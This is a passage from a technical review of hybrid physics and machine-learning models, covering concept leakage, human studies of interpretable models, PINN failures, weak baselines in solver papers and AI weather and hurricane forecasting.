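| None | 85.1 / 0.1 | 99.3 / 0.2 | 98.1 / 0.3 |
| Reconstruction | 79.8 / 0.1 | 99.5 / 0.1 | 76.3 / 0.0 |
| Equal use | 98.1 / 0.1 | 99.4 / 0.1 | 81.9 / 53.9 |
| Some digit labels | 84.9 / 0.1 | 99.3 / 21.5 | 98.1 / 0.2 |
| Labels and equal use | 91.9 / 88.0 | 99.4 / 41.5 | 98.2 / 98.6 |
| All three | 95.4 / 96.2 | 99.5 / 47.2 | 98.1 / 98.5 |

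No single remedy was enough, and the accuracy of the sums was a poor guide to choosing one. For DeepProbLog, equal use gave the most accurate sums but left almost all the digits wrong. Combining equal use with labels worked for two of the systems. Semantic Loss did worse, probably because it predicts the sum with a separate network layer, which can compensate for wrong digits.

Training on a second task worked much better where one was available. The digit scores of all three systems were about zero when a few digit pairs were labelled only with their sums, 38% to 78% with only products, and at least 98% with both. This agrees with the earlier count of possible readings.

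*Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) reports that prototypes, which are reference examples that a network compares with its input, also greatly reduce shortcuts in several systems. One DeepProbLog baseline in the paper had a concept accuracy of 64% but an F1 score of only 0.08. Accuracy can be fairly high when a network reports the most common value most of the time.

### Concept bottlenecks and leakage

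A concept bottleneck model, which Koh and colleagues popularised in 2020, learns from examples labelled with both concepts and final answers. To identify a bird, one network might estimate whether it has red wings and a curved bill, and a simple predictor would then choose the species from those estimates. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) explains that the image can affect the answer only through the predicted concepts. Concept labels make reasoning shortcuts less likely, but another problem can still occur.

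The network usually predicts each concept as a score, and the score can carry information beyond whether the concept is present, a problem known as leakage. Suppose two species both have red wings. The network could score "red wings" at 0.7 for one species and 0.9 for the other, and the predictor could use the difference to tell them apart, even though both scores mean yes. A user who reads "red wings" as the reason for the answer would be misled.

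One test compares the information that the score and the true concept carry about the answer:

leakage = information(score, answer) − information(true concept, answer)

In the example, the true concept carries no information about which of the two species is in the picture. If the species are equally common, the score carries one bit of information about the species, so the leakage is one bit. A second measure makes the same comparison for pairs of concepts, to detect whether the score for one contains extra information about the other. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports both measures for four designs, each trained once.

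| Design | Leakage about the answer | Leakage between concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard concept bottleneck | 0.052 | 0.012 |
| Concept embedding model | 0.098 | 0.024 |
| Probabilistic bottleneck | 0.108 | 0.041 |
| Energy-based bottleneck | 0.002 | 0.000 |

The energy-based model's leakage score is almost zero because the model predicts the answer from the image and not from its concepts. It would pass a leakage test even though its concepts may not explain the answer at all. A low leakage score is therefore useful only if the predictor depends on the concepts.

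Another test is to replace wrong concept values with the true ones by hand, which should improve the answers. But in the bird example, replacing 0.7 and 0.9 with 1 removes the hidden difference, so the predictor can no longer separate the species. *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (2025) found this effect in jointly trained models that pass unbounded scores to the predictor. When the list of concepts was incomplete, these models became less accurate as the researchers corrected more concepts.

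*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) likewise reports that the accuracy of jointly trained models dipped partway through a series of corrections. Models restricted to yes-or-no concepts leaked less information and eventually reached high accuracy, but they started much lower. With a penalty on surplus information in the concepts, accuracy improved steadily with each correction.

### Joint and sequential training

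Joint training adjusts the concept network and the predictor together. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) gives the usual objective:

error in the answers + λ × error in the concepts

A small λ puts more weight on the answers, so training more strongly favors concept scores that carry hidden information useful for predicting them. Sequential training, the counterpart of two-stage training, fits and freezes the concept network before fitting the predictor, so the answers can't influence the concepts.

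Marconato and colleagues compared the two approaches with DeepProbLog on real dashboard-camera images, where rules connect 21 concepts to four driving actions. Since the rules are fixed, their sequential version had to train only the concept network.

| Training | F1 for actions | F1 for concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Action labels only | 71.4% | 39.4% |
| Action and concept labels, jointly | 68.2% | 60.5% |
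| Concept labels only, then frozen | 64.8% | 60.3% |

Joint training gave better actions than keeping the concepts frozen, with almost the same average concept score. It may have improved the concepts that matter most for driving, or put extra information into the concept probabilities. The averages don't show which. Neither approach learned the concepts for turning left, because many of their labels were wrong.

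The better concepts also required far more labelling. Labelling all 21 concepts in the 16,082 training images takes about 338,000 yes-or-no decisions, compared with about 64,000 for the four actions. Anyone who claims that such a system is both transparent and data-efficient should count those labels.

Sequential training doesn't always reduce accuracy much. *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tested a design that ranks concepts by usefulness and identifies bird species in photographs. With sequential training, its accuracy was 72.1% using 16 concepts and 73.8% using 112. A standard sequential model reached 69.9%, and a jointly trained model with only 16 concepts reached 65.8%. The jointly trained result comes from a separate experiment, so it doesn't establish that sequential training is more accurate.

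The paper calls its sequential procedure "zero-leakage", which seems too strong. Sequential training prevents the answers from shaping the concept scores, but the scores can still contain extra information by accident. If red wings are easier to see in one species, that species will tend to get higher scores for red wings, and the predictor can learn to use the difference. Even yes-or-no concepts can leak a little, since if the concept network often misses the red wings of one species, those errors can help the predictor identify it. Training the predictor on the true concepts would keep it from learning these patterns, but it would also not learn to handle the concept network's mistakes.

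## Experiments on whether people can use a transparent model

A visible latent variable is useful only if someone can use it. In the river model, a forecaster who sees 100 mm of storage and a k of 20 days can work out that the model will predict 5 mm a day. If the past month was dry, the forecaster may judge 100 mm too high, change it to 60 mm and get 3 mm a day. The change improves the forecast only if the forecaster notices the error and knows a better value, and if better storage values lead to better flow predictions. Experiments with people can test these steps, though most have used models simpler than a hybrid.

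### Pricing apartments with a visible formula

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues report four experiments with a total of 3,800 people recruited online. They preregistered all four, meaning they recorded their hypotheses before collecting the data.

Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments after seeing the same eight facts about each one. Four groups also saw the same predicted price from a linear regression, while a fifth group had no model. The four groups differed in whether the model used two of the facts or all eight, and in whether participants could see its coefficients. The two-feature model added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot.

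After practising on ten apartments, participants went through twelve new ones. For each, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate. The first ten of the new apartments were ordinary. The last, which the researchers had invented, had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The model added $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms, regardless of the apartment's size.

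The 2021 version gives the results in dollars. The table shows averages from the first experiment, which had 1,250 participants. The first three numeric columns cover the ten ordinary apartments.

| Model shown | Error in guessing the model's prediction | Gap between own estimate and model's | Error in own estimate | Estimate for three-bathroom apartment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two features, visible | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 | $1.48 million |
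| Eight features, visible | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 | $1.38 million |
| Two features, hidden | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 | $1.36 million |
| Eight features, hidden | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 | $1.25 million |
| No model | – | – | $331,000 | – |

Participants could simulate the model better when they saw the short formula, with guesses 36% closer to the model's predictions than when the same formula was hidden. Seeing eight coefficients did not help, and participants who saw them made the worst guesses.

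Transparency did not lead people to follow the model more closely on ordinary apartments, where it was more accurate than they were and following it would have improved their estimates. Participants who saw the two-feature formula strayed $4,000 further from their model's predictions than those given the hidden eight-feature model. The standard error was about $6,000 (calculated from the reported test statistic), so a large benefit from transparency is unlikely. Having either model reduced people's errors by about $100,000.

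Transparency made people worse at noticing a large error. People who saw the coefficients valued the three-bathroom apartment about $125,000 higher, on average, than people who did not. That apartment has no true price, but the formula clearly overvalues it. The model also overpriced the eleventh apartment, a real one with one bedroom and two bathrooms. People who saw the coefficients made larger errors on it than people who didn't, and people with no model made the smallest errors.

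The second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices cut to a tenth, gave similar results. In the third, 1,000 people estimated every price before they saw the model and then revised their estimates. This time, seeing the coefficients did not make people worse at correcting the model's errors.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that people overlooked the odd layout because they were busy with the coefficients. The fourth experiment left out the step of guessing the model's prediction and showed half of its 800 participants a warning about unusual combinations of rooms. Without the warning, a visible formula again made people less likely to correct the model's prices for two apartments it had overpriced. With the warning, the effect disappeared for one apartment (p = 0.996) but may have partly remained for the other (p = 0.10). Both remedies, estimating first and flagging unusual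 cases, also work with an opaque model.

A regression with two visible coefficients is about as easy to follow as a model can be. The river hybrid whose parameters come from an LSTM would be much harder to follow.

### Editing emails and sparrows

Concept bottleneck models let users change an intermediate quantity by editing a concept. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) tested this with 705 members of the public. In one study, 363 people judged whether emails were fraudulent, using concepts such as "time pressure". In the other, 342 people distinguished two species of sparrow, using concepts such as "striped chest". Each person judged ten items, the model got eight of the ten right, and nobody learned whether their answers were correct. The table gives people's accuracy with different kinds of help.

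| Help from the model | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Its answer | 81% | 79% |
| Its answer and six concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Its answer and six editable concepts | 83% | 83% |

Someone who accepted every answer from the model would have scored 80%, so the best groups scored only 2 or 3 points higher than the model alone. The differences among the three groups that received help were not statistically significant in either study.

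People were more likely to change wrong concepts than correct ones, but they left most of the errors in place. In emails, they changed 22% of the wrong concepts and 9% of the correct ones. For sparrows, the figures were 33% and 5%. Editing was associated with better answers only for sparrows, where people were right 88% of the time when they edited and 79% when they didn't. This is probably because anyone can see whether a bird's chest is striped, while "time pressure" in an email is a matter of opinion.

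About a third of the participants who could edit never did. Excluding them raises the editing group's accuracy on sparrows to 86%, significantly above the 79% for people who saw only the model's answer (p = 0.049). But the groups being compared are then no longer randomly assigned, and people who choose to edit may also be more attentive. Bogani and colleagues acknowledge this but point out that excluding the same kind of participant made no comparable difference for emails. That makes attentiveness a less likely explanation, though it could still matter more in the unfamiliar sparrow task.

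Results were mixed when the model was wrong. When it misclassified an email, people who saw its concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only its answer. When it misclassified a sparrow, people who could edit the concepts were right 60% of the time. The other published averages imply that people were right about 50% of the time when they could see the concepts but not edit them, and about 69% of the time with no help. The sparrow differences were not statistically significant, and they provide no evidence that concepts protect people from a wrong answer.

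### Better concepts without better answers

In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025), correcting a latent variable often did not improve the model's prediction. Twelve doctors with expertise in dermatology each diagnosed ten skin images using a model whose latent variables were 22 clinical concepts. The model was right on 70% of these images. Seven of the doctors made 93 changes to the concepts for 32 images.

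The edited concepts were mostly at least as accurate as the model's own, but the model's diagnoses mostly did not improve. Only 14 of the edits changed a diagnosis. Doctors who edited were right 78.6% of the time, compared with 78.0% for those who did not. With twelve doctors, the study could not have detected a modest benefit.

Furby and colleagues suggest that the model weighs the concepts differently from people. Leakage could have the same effect.

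They also argue that editing helped the doctors trust the model about as much as it deserved. The doctors agreed with its first diagnosis on 66% of the images they edited, close to its actual accuracy, and on 82% of the others. But doctors probably edit when they already disagree with a diagnosis, which would produce the same difference even if editing had no effect on trust.

In a second study, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played Blackjack with advice from an accurate model or a deliberately weakened one. The concepts were facts about the cards, such as the player's total. Seeing them improved people's choice of moves (p = 0.042), but editing them brought no significant further gain. Players who edited agreed with the model more often, even where this did not make them more accurate. Bogani and colleagues criticise the small groups of 13 and the use of sliders, which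 let a player set a yes-or-no fact to a value between yes and no.

### Human intervention without humans

Papers that introduce new concept models often report larger gains from "human intervention", but software makes the corrections. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) automatically raised the score of every concept labelled as present, which increased accuracy from 81.7% to 87.1% on a large set of everyday images and from 76.5% to 83.2% on birds. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) added one concept typical of the correct class to each image's caption, which a user could do reliably only by already knowing that class. This raised accuracy by 12 to 14 points on the classes the model most often got wrong.

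*Less Annotation, More Interpretation* (2026) reports a similar test on cancer images more carefully. Replacing every wrong concept with the true one improved AUC (where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) by 0.011 to 0.139. The paper calls this an oracle analysis because it assumes that someone knows which concepts are wrong, and it leaves tests with radiologists to future work.

Such tests estimate what perfect corrections could achieve. Bogani and colleagues' participants changed between a fifth and a third of the wrong concepts, so real gains would probably be much smaller. Bogani and colleagues also point out that the standard data set of bird images labels concepts by species, so a bird photographed from behind may still have the label "striped breast". Correcting a model with these labels gives it information about the species that no user could get from the photograph.

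### Readers who already know the equations

Most of these participants were laypeople, while the intended reader of a river model is a hydrologist who has used its equations for years. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues accept that experts might behave differently, and their own work gives an example. They could design the three-bathroom apartment because the coefficients showed them where the formula would fail. Transparency therefore helped the model's builders find a weakness that participants using the same formula often missed.

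Medical studies partly support the reply, though more for trust than for accuracy. In *Diagrammatization and Abduction to Improve AI Interpretability With Domain-Aligned Explanations* (2023), seven medical students diagnosed heart murmurs with an AI system. They trusted diagrams of the murmur's shape, which matched their training, more than highlighted parts of the recording. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026) reports that 16 clinicians became more confident with an interpretable system but not significantly more accurate. Senior clinicians checked its output more actively than junior ones did. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues found that explanations like a dermatologist's own did improve diagnosis.

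River forecasting is a closer test, because forecasters at the US National Weather Service routinely adjust an explicit hydrological model. Zhu, Wasti and colleagues (2021), in *Techniques to evaluate the modifier process of National Weather Service flood forecasts*, examined adjustments to recent rain, soil moisture and the unit hydrograph, which describes how quickly runoff reaches the river. They ran the model with preset levels of each adjustment for floods between 1990 and 2018 in four Ohio Valley catchments. The adjustments did not systematically improve the forecasts, and in winter the results favored leaving the model unadjusted. But the study didn't use forecasters' actual decisions, and a forecaster's skill may lie in knowing when to adjust.

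Zhu and colleagues mention that the Weather Service accepts soil moisture values that are systematically too high, so that the model does not underestimate floods. The model's soil moisture variable therefore does not faithfully represent actual soil moisture. A hydrologist who corrected it to the true value could make a flood forecast worse, much as the dermatologists' better concepts often failed to improve the diagnosis. An expert would need to know how the model behaves as well as how the catchment does.

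*The Value of Forecasters-in-the-Loop in Real-Time Flood Forecasting* (Tran, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared machine learning models with official forecasts, which combine an explicit model with expert adjustments. According to Eos' *Keeping Humans in the Loop Improves Flood Forecasting*, the comparison covered 50 places in California and Nevada from 2012 to 2022. The official forecasts were generally better up to 96 hours ahead, though machine learning could be better at very short range. This was true even when the machine learning models received the weather that actually occurred, while the forecasters had to rely on weather forecasts. The result is good evidence for combining experts with an explicit model, but it doesn't show how much the experts' adjustments contributed. Measuring that would require a comparison with the same model left unadjusted.

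Software can also make such corrections. Robert Hartman points out in slides on data assimilation (using new measurements to update a model) that a consistent automatic method is more reproducible than forecasters' subjective adjustments. A named store is still useful then because the software can compare it with measurements, but nobody has to read it.

Neither the four experiments by Bogani, Furby and their colleagues nor the study of 16 clinicians used a hybrid with an explicit domain model. Concept bottleneck models resemble such a hybrid, but their final step is learned. The river forecasters had an explicit model without a learned component. *Editable XAI* (2026) is the closest study. Its 14 participants wrote and edited rules, then tried to predict the output of an AI model trained with those rules. The study was designed to find out what people need from a rule editor, not whether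 the rules lead to better decisions.

In a direct test, researchers could give hydrologists either the standard British river hybrid or the one with the Nonsense model, and ask them to find and correct errors in soil moisture. If the hydrologists did equally well with both, having the right equations would have helped them little.

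## What reviews of published comparisons found

Much of the evidence for hybrids comes from papers that introduce a method and compare it with other methods that the same researchers chose and ran. Other groups have since reviewed some of these comparisons, most thoroughly for neural networks that solve differential equations. The best-known network of this kind is the physics-informed neural network (PINN), which uses penalty coupling.

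### A simple equation that defeats the network

A PINN can work without any measurements, since the equation and the starting state may be enough to determine the solution. Suppose a current carries dye around a ring-shaped channel at speed β:

∂u/∂t + β ∂u/∂x = 0

Here u is how far the dye's concentration is above or below average, x is the position from 0 to 2π, and t is time. If the pattern starts as sin x, the solution is sin(x − βt), which is the same pattern moved along the channel. A PINN with output û minimises

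average of (û(x, 0) − sin x)² + λ × average of (∂û/∂t + β ∂û/∂x)² + average of (û(0, t) − û(2π, t))²

The first term measures the error in the starting pattern, the second the violation of the equation, and the third any mismatch where the two ends of the channel meet. The software checks the equation at places and times called collocation points.

Krishnapriyan, Gholami and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing possible failure modes in physics-informed neural networks*, trained a four-layer network on this problem at different speeds. The table gives errors relative to the size of the true solution, so predicting zero everywhere would give an error of 100%.

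| Speed β | Error, ordinary training | Error, β raised in stages |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 75% | 1.0% |
| 30 | 90% | 2.0% |
| 40 | 96% | 5.3% |

The equation was exactly right, so misspecification can't explain the failure. The network was also large enough, because the same network did well when β started low and was raised gradually during training. Another remedy was to train on one short period at a time, using the end of each period as the start of the next. For an equation that combines a chemical reaction with diffusion, this reduced errors from 51–96% to 1.2–2.4%. Adjusting λ was not enough, because a smaller λ made the objective easier to minimise but led to solutions that violated the equation.

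A network can easily settle on zero here, which is wrong, because zero satisfies the second and third terms exactly. The network can match sin x at the start, drop quickly to zero and stay there, violating the equation only during the drop.

### Rounding errors or overfitting

Krishnapriyan and colleagues blamed the shape of the objective, which they thought trapped the optimiser. In *FP64 is All You Need* (2025), Xu, Liu and colleagues blamed rounding errors instead. The usual optimiser stops when the objective barely changes from one step to the next, and rounding in 32-bit arithmetic can make it stop too early. When Xu, Liu and colleagues switched a failed network to 64-bit arithmetic and continued training, the objective fell slightly and the error fell steeply.

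In *PINNs Failure Modes are Overfitting*, Andersen and Matsubara (2026) attribute the failures to the network satisfying the equation at the collocation points but violating it between them. The 64-bit networks had succeeded with about 10,000 points, but a 64-bit network with 144 points failed on an equation for waves. Andersen and Matsubara added a penalty on how steeply the violation changes around each point, which makes it harder for the network to satisfy the equation only at the points. The table compares their results with the published 64-bit ones on four standard test equations.

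| Equation | 64-bit alone: error | Points | 64-bit with slope penalty: error | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dye in a current (β = 50) | 0.72% | 10,403 | 0.0005% | 800 |
| Reaction | 5.0% | 10,403 | 0.003% | 456 |
| Waves | 0.81% | 10,504 | 0.04% | 444 |
| Allen–Cahn (separating phases) | 5.5% | 10,504 | 0.04% | 4,396 |

Collocation points take computing time but no measurements, so using fewer of them does not improve data efficiency. The slope penalty also extracts more information from each point. Still, the errors are so much lower that the original failure looks solved for these four equations. The explanation also shows why the learning-rate theorems for penalty coupling did not rule out the failure, since most of them assume a penalty that covers the whole region.

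An independent test of the 64-bit remedy seems less favourable at first. *Neither Precision Nor Architecture Alone* (He and Yuan, 2026), a partly preregistered study, counted a run as successful if its error was below 5%. For the dye equation at β = 50, a standard network succeeded in none of five runs with 32-bit arithmetic and one of five with 64-bit. A different network, trained with a penalty for disagreement between its predictions for overlapping periods, succeeded in two of five runs with 32-bit and three of five with 64-bit.

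Counting successes misses most of the effect of 64-bit arithmetic. With 32 bits, the standard network's errors were between 80% and 101%. With 64 bits, four of the five runs had errors between 4.5% and 8%, and the fifth had an error of 74%. Three of those four narrowly missed the threshold. He and Yuan do show that a single run is not enough to judge a remedy. In one run of the other network, switching to 64 bits raised the error from just under 5% to 129%.

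Hybrid models can still fail on harder equations. Morrow, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Expressive Shallow Networks for Physics-Informed Learning*, modelled high-frequency sound in molten metal and gave each network the equation and 136 values from a conventional simulation. Five established designs typically failed, even with 64-bit arithmetic and a better optimiser. The team's own design, a shallow network built from polynomials, had an error of around 1%. For the higher vibrations of a beam, it needed 64-bit arithmetic and the better optimiser too.

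### A wrong equation with a low training error

The training objective of a physics-informed neural network (PINN) measures agreement with the equation the network was given, so a low value is no evidence that the equation is right. McShannon and Dietrich (2026), in *Parameter misspecification in physics-informed neural networks*, tested this by training networks with a deliberately wrong coefficient. In one test problem, a fluid in a box with a moving lid, coefficient errors of 5% to 100% changed the predicted flow by 26% to 71%, but after a typical amount of training the objective stayed within the normal variation between runs.

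They also developed a check that recovers the coefficient from the trained network. The equation's terms are divided into those without the coefficient, A, and those it multiplies, B, and the estimate is the value of ν that brings A − νB closest to zero:

ν = (sum of A × B) / (sum of B²)

For one equation, the check detected every coefficient error of 2% or more and wrongly flagged 3 of 300 correct networks. It compares the coefficient used in training with the documented one, so it can catch a typing mistake or a confusion of units. It can't show whether the documented value is correct for the real fluid. Showing that requires measurements, and the wrong-model test used on rivers would have to compare errors on held-out measurements instead of training objectives.

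### Conventional solvers given the same measurements

Researchers often recommend PINNs for problems with scarce or noisy measurements and an unknown quantity in the equation. This use is closer to the data-efficiency claim, but a conventional solver can use the same equation and measurements. It starts with an estimate of the unknown quantity, solves the equation, compares the solution with the data and adjusts the estimate.

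Jekic, Natsaridou and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the robustness of Physics-Informed Neural Networks to noise for Inverse Problems*, compared physics-informed neural networks (PINNs) with a conventional method for finding a fluid's viscosity. In a two-dimensional flow with noise as large as the highest starting velocity, the conventional method's average prediction error was 0.0013, against 0.01 for the best PINN variant. In three dimensions, the conventional method was still usually more accurate, but it got stuck in about a fifth of runs and took 19.9 hours on average, against 10.8 for the PINN. Jekic and colleagues also found the PINN easier to set up. The two-dimensional test used about 99,000 measurements to find one number, so it is better evidence about noise than about scarce data.

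Zhang, Alla and Karniadakis (2026), in *Adjoint Method versus Physics-Informed Neural Networks in PDE-Constrained Inverse Problems*, included a test that used only 81 pressure readings, with 1% noise, to map how easily water flows through different parts of a simulated porous material. The PINN's error was 27.0% and the conventional method's was 28.7%, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. The PINN took 196 seconds and the conventional method took 1.9 seconds.

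Without noise, the conventional method was better, with an error of 8.7% against 19.1%. Part of that advantage came from the set-up, because the method searched only among combinations of the 128 patterns that the researchers had used to create the true map.

The PINN was 6 to 14 times faster on three time-dependent problems, but on one of them, finding the viscosity of a fluid flowing past a cylinder, it was about ten times less accurate.

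A pure learner could not have produced the map from 81 pressure readings alone, because it would have had no information about how pressure depends on the material. The equation supplied that information and made the reconstruction possible. With realistic noise, the neural network added no accuracy, and comparing the PINN only with a pure learner would not have shown this.

### Seventy-six claims of faster solvers

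McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, reviewed a wider set of machine-learning methods for solving equations for fluids and related systems. They searched the publication lists of 258 researchers and the papers that cite two influential articles, up to April 2023, and found 358 candidates. Of these, 82 compared a learned solver with a conventional one on speed or computation required. The review left out PINNs because they were already known to be slower than conventional solvers at solving equations without measurements.

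In 76 of the 82 articles, the researchers reported that the learned solver won. McGreivy and Hakim checked each of these against two rules:

- The comparison must be at equal accuracy or equal running time. Any conventional solver can run faster on a coarser grid, so it is unfair to time a very accurate solution against a rough one.
- The conventional solver must be an efficient one for that equation.

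The reviewers judged that 60 of the 76 articles (79%) broke at least one rule, 2 probably did, and 14 made a fair comparison. When in doubt, they counted a rule as satisfied.

They then repeated ten of the comparisons with better conventional solvers. The conventional solver won seven. The table shows four of the ten.

| Equation | Published result for the learned solver | Result against a stronger solver |
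|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional fluid flow | 1,000 times faster | 7 times faster |
| Burgers' equation (a simplified fluid) | 1,000 times faster | 10 times slower |
| Dye in a current | 24 times faster | 10 times slower |
| Poisson's equation (used for pressure) | 12 times faster | 35 to 500 times slower |

Most of the ten papers were well known and dealt with simple shapes in one or two dimensions, where conventional solvers are especially good. The share of reversals might be lower for complicated three-dimensional problems.

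McGreivy and Hakim also found signs that researchers leave out unfavourable results. In a random sample of articles from the field, 232 abstracts mentioned good or bad experimental results. Of these, 220 mentioned only good results and none mentioned only bad ones. In another random sample of 60 PINN papers on fluids, where the learned solver would be expected to be slower, only 5 gave the speed comparison in the abstract, compared with 61 of the 76 articles that reported that the learned solver did better.

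These findings concern speed and accuracy in solving known equations, so the 79% does not estimate how many data-efficiency claims are wrong. These papers also test a network against a conventional solver as the baseline, whereas in a test of data efficiency the pure learner is the baseline. Both rules still have close counterparts in such a test. Comparing solvers at equal accuracy corresponds to comparing learning curves at equal error, and choosing an efficient solver corresponds to tuning the pure learner. The comparison with the LSTM trained on sixteen lake temperatures probably breaks the rule about tuning.

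### Explainability in neurosymbolic research

Zhang and Sheng (2024), in *Neuro-Symbolic AI*, reviewed 191 studies published since 2013 and classified them by how explainable their design and behaviour are. They concluded that the benefits of adding symbolic parts were "less evident than imagined". This conclusion is a judgement about the systems and does not measure how well people understand them. Such a classification can identify systems with readable rules, but finding out whether the concepts in those rules are faithful requires tests like those on digits and driving scenes.

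Samadi and Schuppert propose two measurements that could make hybrids easier to compare. The structural violation rate is the share of the model's belief that falls on states that violate its equations or rules. Belief dispersion is how widely that belief spreads over the unknown quantities. In their experiments on noisy classification, models that scored higher on both measurements varied more in accuracy.

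Neither measurement detects a high-confidence error that satisfies the rules. For example, the network that swaps 0 and 1 in the two-bit XOR task scores zero on both if it assigns probability 1 to its readings.

### What a sound comparison reports

A study that credits a hybrid's performance to its domain model should report results for:

- **A tuned pure learner.** It should have the same inputs as the hybrid and as much tuning, and the candidates should include small, simple models when data are scarce.
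- **The domain model alone.** Researchers should fit it to the same data with a good conventional method, since the equations may account for the whole gain.
- **A wrong domain model.** It needs the same tuning and freedom to adjust as the right one, and researchers should judge both on measurements kept out of training.
- **A full learning curve.** It should show the results of separate training runs for each model and count any measurements used earlier to calibrate the domain model.

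## What forecasters and other users have adopted

Weather services, flood forecasters, health agencies and makers of medical devices must choose between explicit models, learned models and hybrids. Their choices are weaker evidence than an experiment, since an organisation may pick a system because it is cheap to run, familiar to staff or acceptable to a regulator. But a system in use also faces tests its designers could not have prepared for, such as next year's hurricanes.

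### A physical solver with learned clouds

The best-known hybrid in weather forecasting is Google's NeuralGCM, which Kochkov, Yuval and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Neural General Circulation Models for Weather and Climate*. A physical solver calculates how air, heat and moisture move around the planet. Its grid squares are 0.7 to 2.8 degrees wide, or roughly 80 to 300 km at the equator, which is far too coarse for individual clouds. A neural network estimates the effects of what the solver misses, including clouds, rain, radiation and small-scale motion. It looks at one vertical column of air at a time, and its output is added to the physical rates of change:

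rate of change = solver(whole atmosphere) + N(one column)

The hybrid model by Kochkov and colleagues uses residual coupling inside the equations. Earlier hybrids used a network that was trained separately and then inserted into a climate model, and the combined model could drift or become unstable. Kochkov and colleagues trained their network with the solver running. They began with 6-hour forecasts and later lengthened them to as much as 5 days, compared them with past weather, and traced the errors back through hundreds of time steps.

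The tests used 732 start times in 2020, which was excluded from training. The ensemble version, which makes many slightly different forecasts, had lower errors than the ensemble of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) for almost all variables and lead times. For the first one to three days, the single-forecast version and GraphCast, a learned model from Google DeepMind, were the most accurate.

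The solver may help most outside the training period. Kochkov and colleagues trained NeuralGCM and GraphCast on data up to the end of 2017 and tested both on data from 2018 to 2022. GraphCast's errors tended to grow in later test years, while NeuralGCM's showed no clear trend.

### Separating rain from evaporation

Most of NeuralGCM's internal quantities, such as wind and temperature, also appear in its training data, so they are not latent variables. Rain and evaporation were exceptions in the first version. The solver tracks the water that moves between columns, so any water the network adds to a column must be evaporation minus rain. If the network adds 2 mm a day, the column could have 3 mm of evaporation and 1 mm of rain, or 7 mm and 5 mm. Kochkov and colleagues acknowledged that the model couldn't separate the two quantities.

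*Neural general circulation models optimized to predict satellite-based precipitation observations* (Yuval, Langmore and colleagues, 2024) separates rainfall from evaporation by using a second network, trained on satellite estimates, to predict rainfall and then calculating evaporation from the water budget. In long simulations, the average error in mean rainfall was 0.45 mm a day, compared with 0.74 for 37 conventional climate simulations. The improvement also held against a rainfall data set not used in training. The check on evaporation was less independent because its training values came from a reconstruction that is partly model output.

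A network can instead predict evaporation, with rain calculated as the remainder in the same water budget. Yuval and colleagues found this version better in many respects, but it sometimes produced negative rain.

For 2020, the model's main version predicted rain better than the ECMWF ensemble on all 15 days of the forecast. It was worse on other variables, which the team attributes to the model's coarse grid.

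An independent group, Chen, Leung and colleagues (2026), has since examined whether NeuralGCM's physics is believable in *Hierarchical Testing of a Hybrid Machine Learning-Physics Global Atmosphere Model*. They started the model from 526 real winter storms in the North Pacific and also ran it for 36 years at a time. It reproduced the storms' development about as well as conventional climate models, but made the storms too large. With the sea surface 2 °C and 4 °C warmer than in reality, its global changes in temperature and rain resembled those of conventional models, but its upper atmosphere responded differently. Kochkov and colleagues had found that the original version departed from expectations at 4 °C. Chen and colleagues compared NeuralGCM only with physical models, so their results don't show that a purely learned model would have failed.

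### Learned forecasters in daily use

ECMWF began running a learned model, AIFS, alongside its physical model, IFS, in February 2025. According to *Beyond Resolution* (2025), AIFS produces a ten-day forecast in minutes and uses about a thousandth of the energy IFS does. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) reports that, in the medium range, AIFS can forecast 12 to 24 hours further ahead than IFS with the same accuracy.

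Hurricanes provide a harder test, because the US National Hurricane Center archives every forecast and scores it after the season. The learned model here comes from Google DeepMind, which trained it on historical global weather and about 45 years of cyclone records, according to Local 10's *This hurricane season two forecast models stand out* (2025). The table gives the average error, in nautical miles, in the predicted position of Atlantic storms in 2025. The figures come from the center's *Forecast Verification Report* by Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026).

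| Forecast | 24 hours ahead | 72 hours | 120 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind (learned) | 26.4 | 66.5 | 173.1 |
| Official forecast | 31.1 | 81.4 | 168.5 |
| ECMWF physical model | 37.8 | 102.7 | 174.5 |
| Regional hurricane model (physical) | 45.1 | 107.1 | 180.2 |
| US global model (physical) | 46.0 | 128.6 | 362.3 |
| Number of forecasts | 170 | 103 | 59 |

At 72 hours, the error of DeepMind's learned model was 18% below that of the official forecast and about half that of the US global model. By 120 hours, it no longer had an advantage over the official forecast. Forecasts come out every six hours and many concern the same storm, so the effective sample is smaller than the number of forecasts. Forecasters could also see the DeepMind model's predictions when they made the official forecast, so the two were not made independently.

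The result has held up so far. Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, reports that by early September 2026 DeepMind's model had the most accurate track forecasts in both the Atlantic and the Pacific, ahead of the official ones. Meszaros (2026), in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*, describes how in October the model predicted from the start that Hurricane Isaias would hit the western Florida Panhandle, when conventional models predicted Louisiana.

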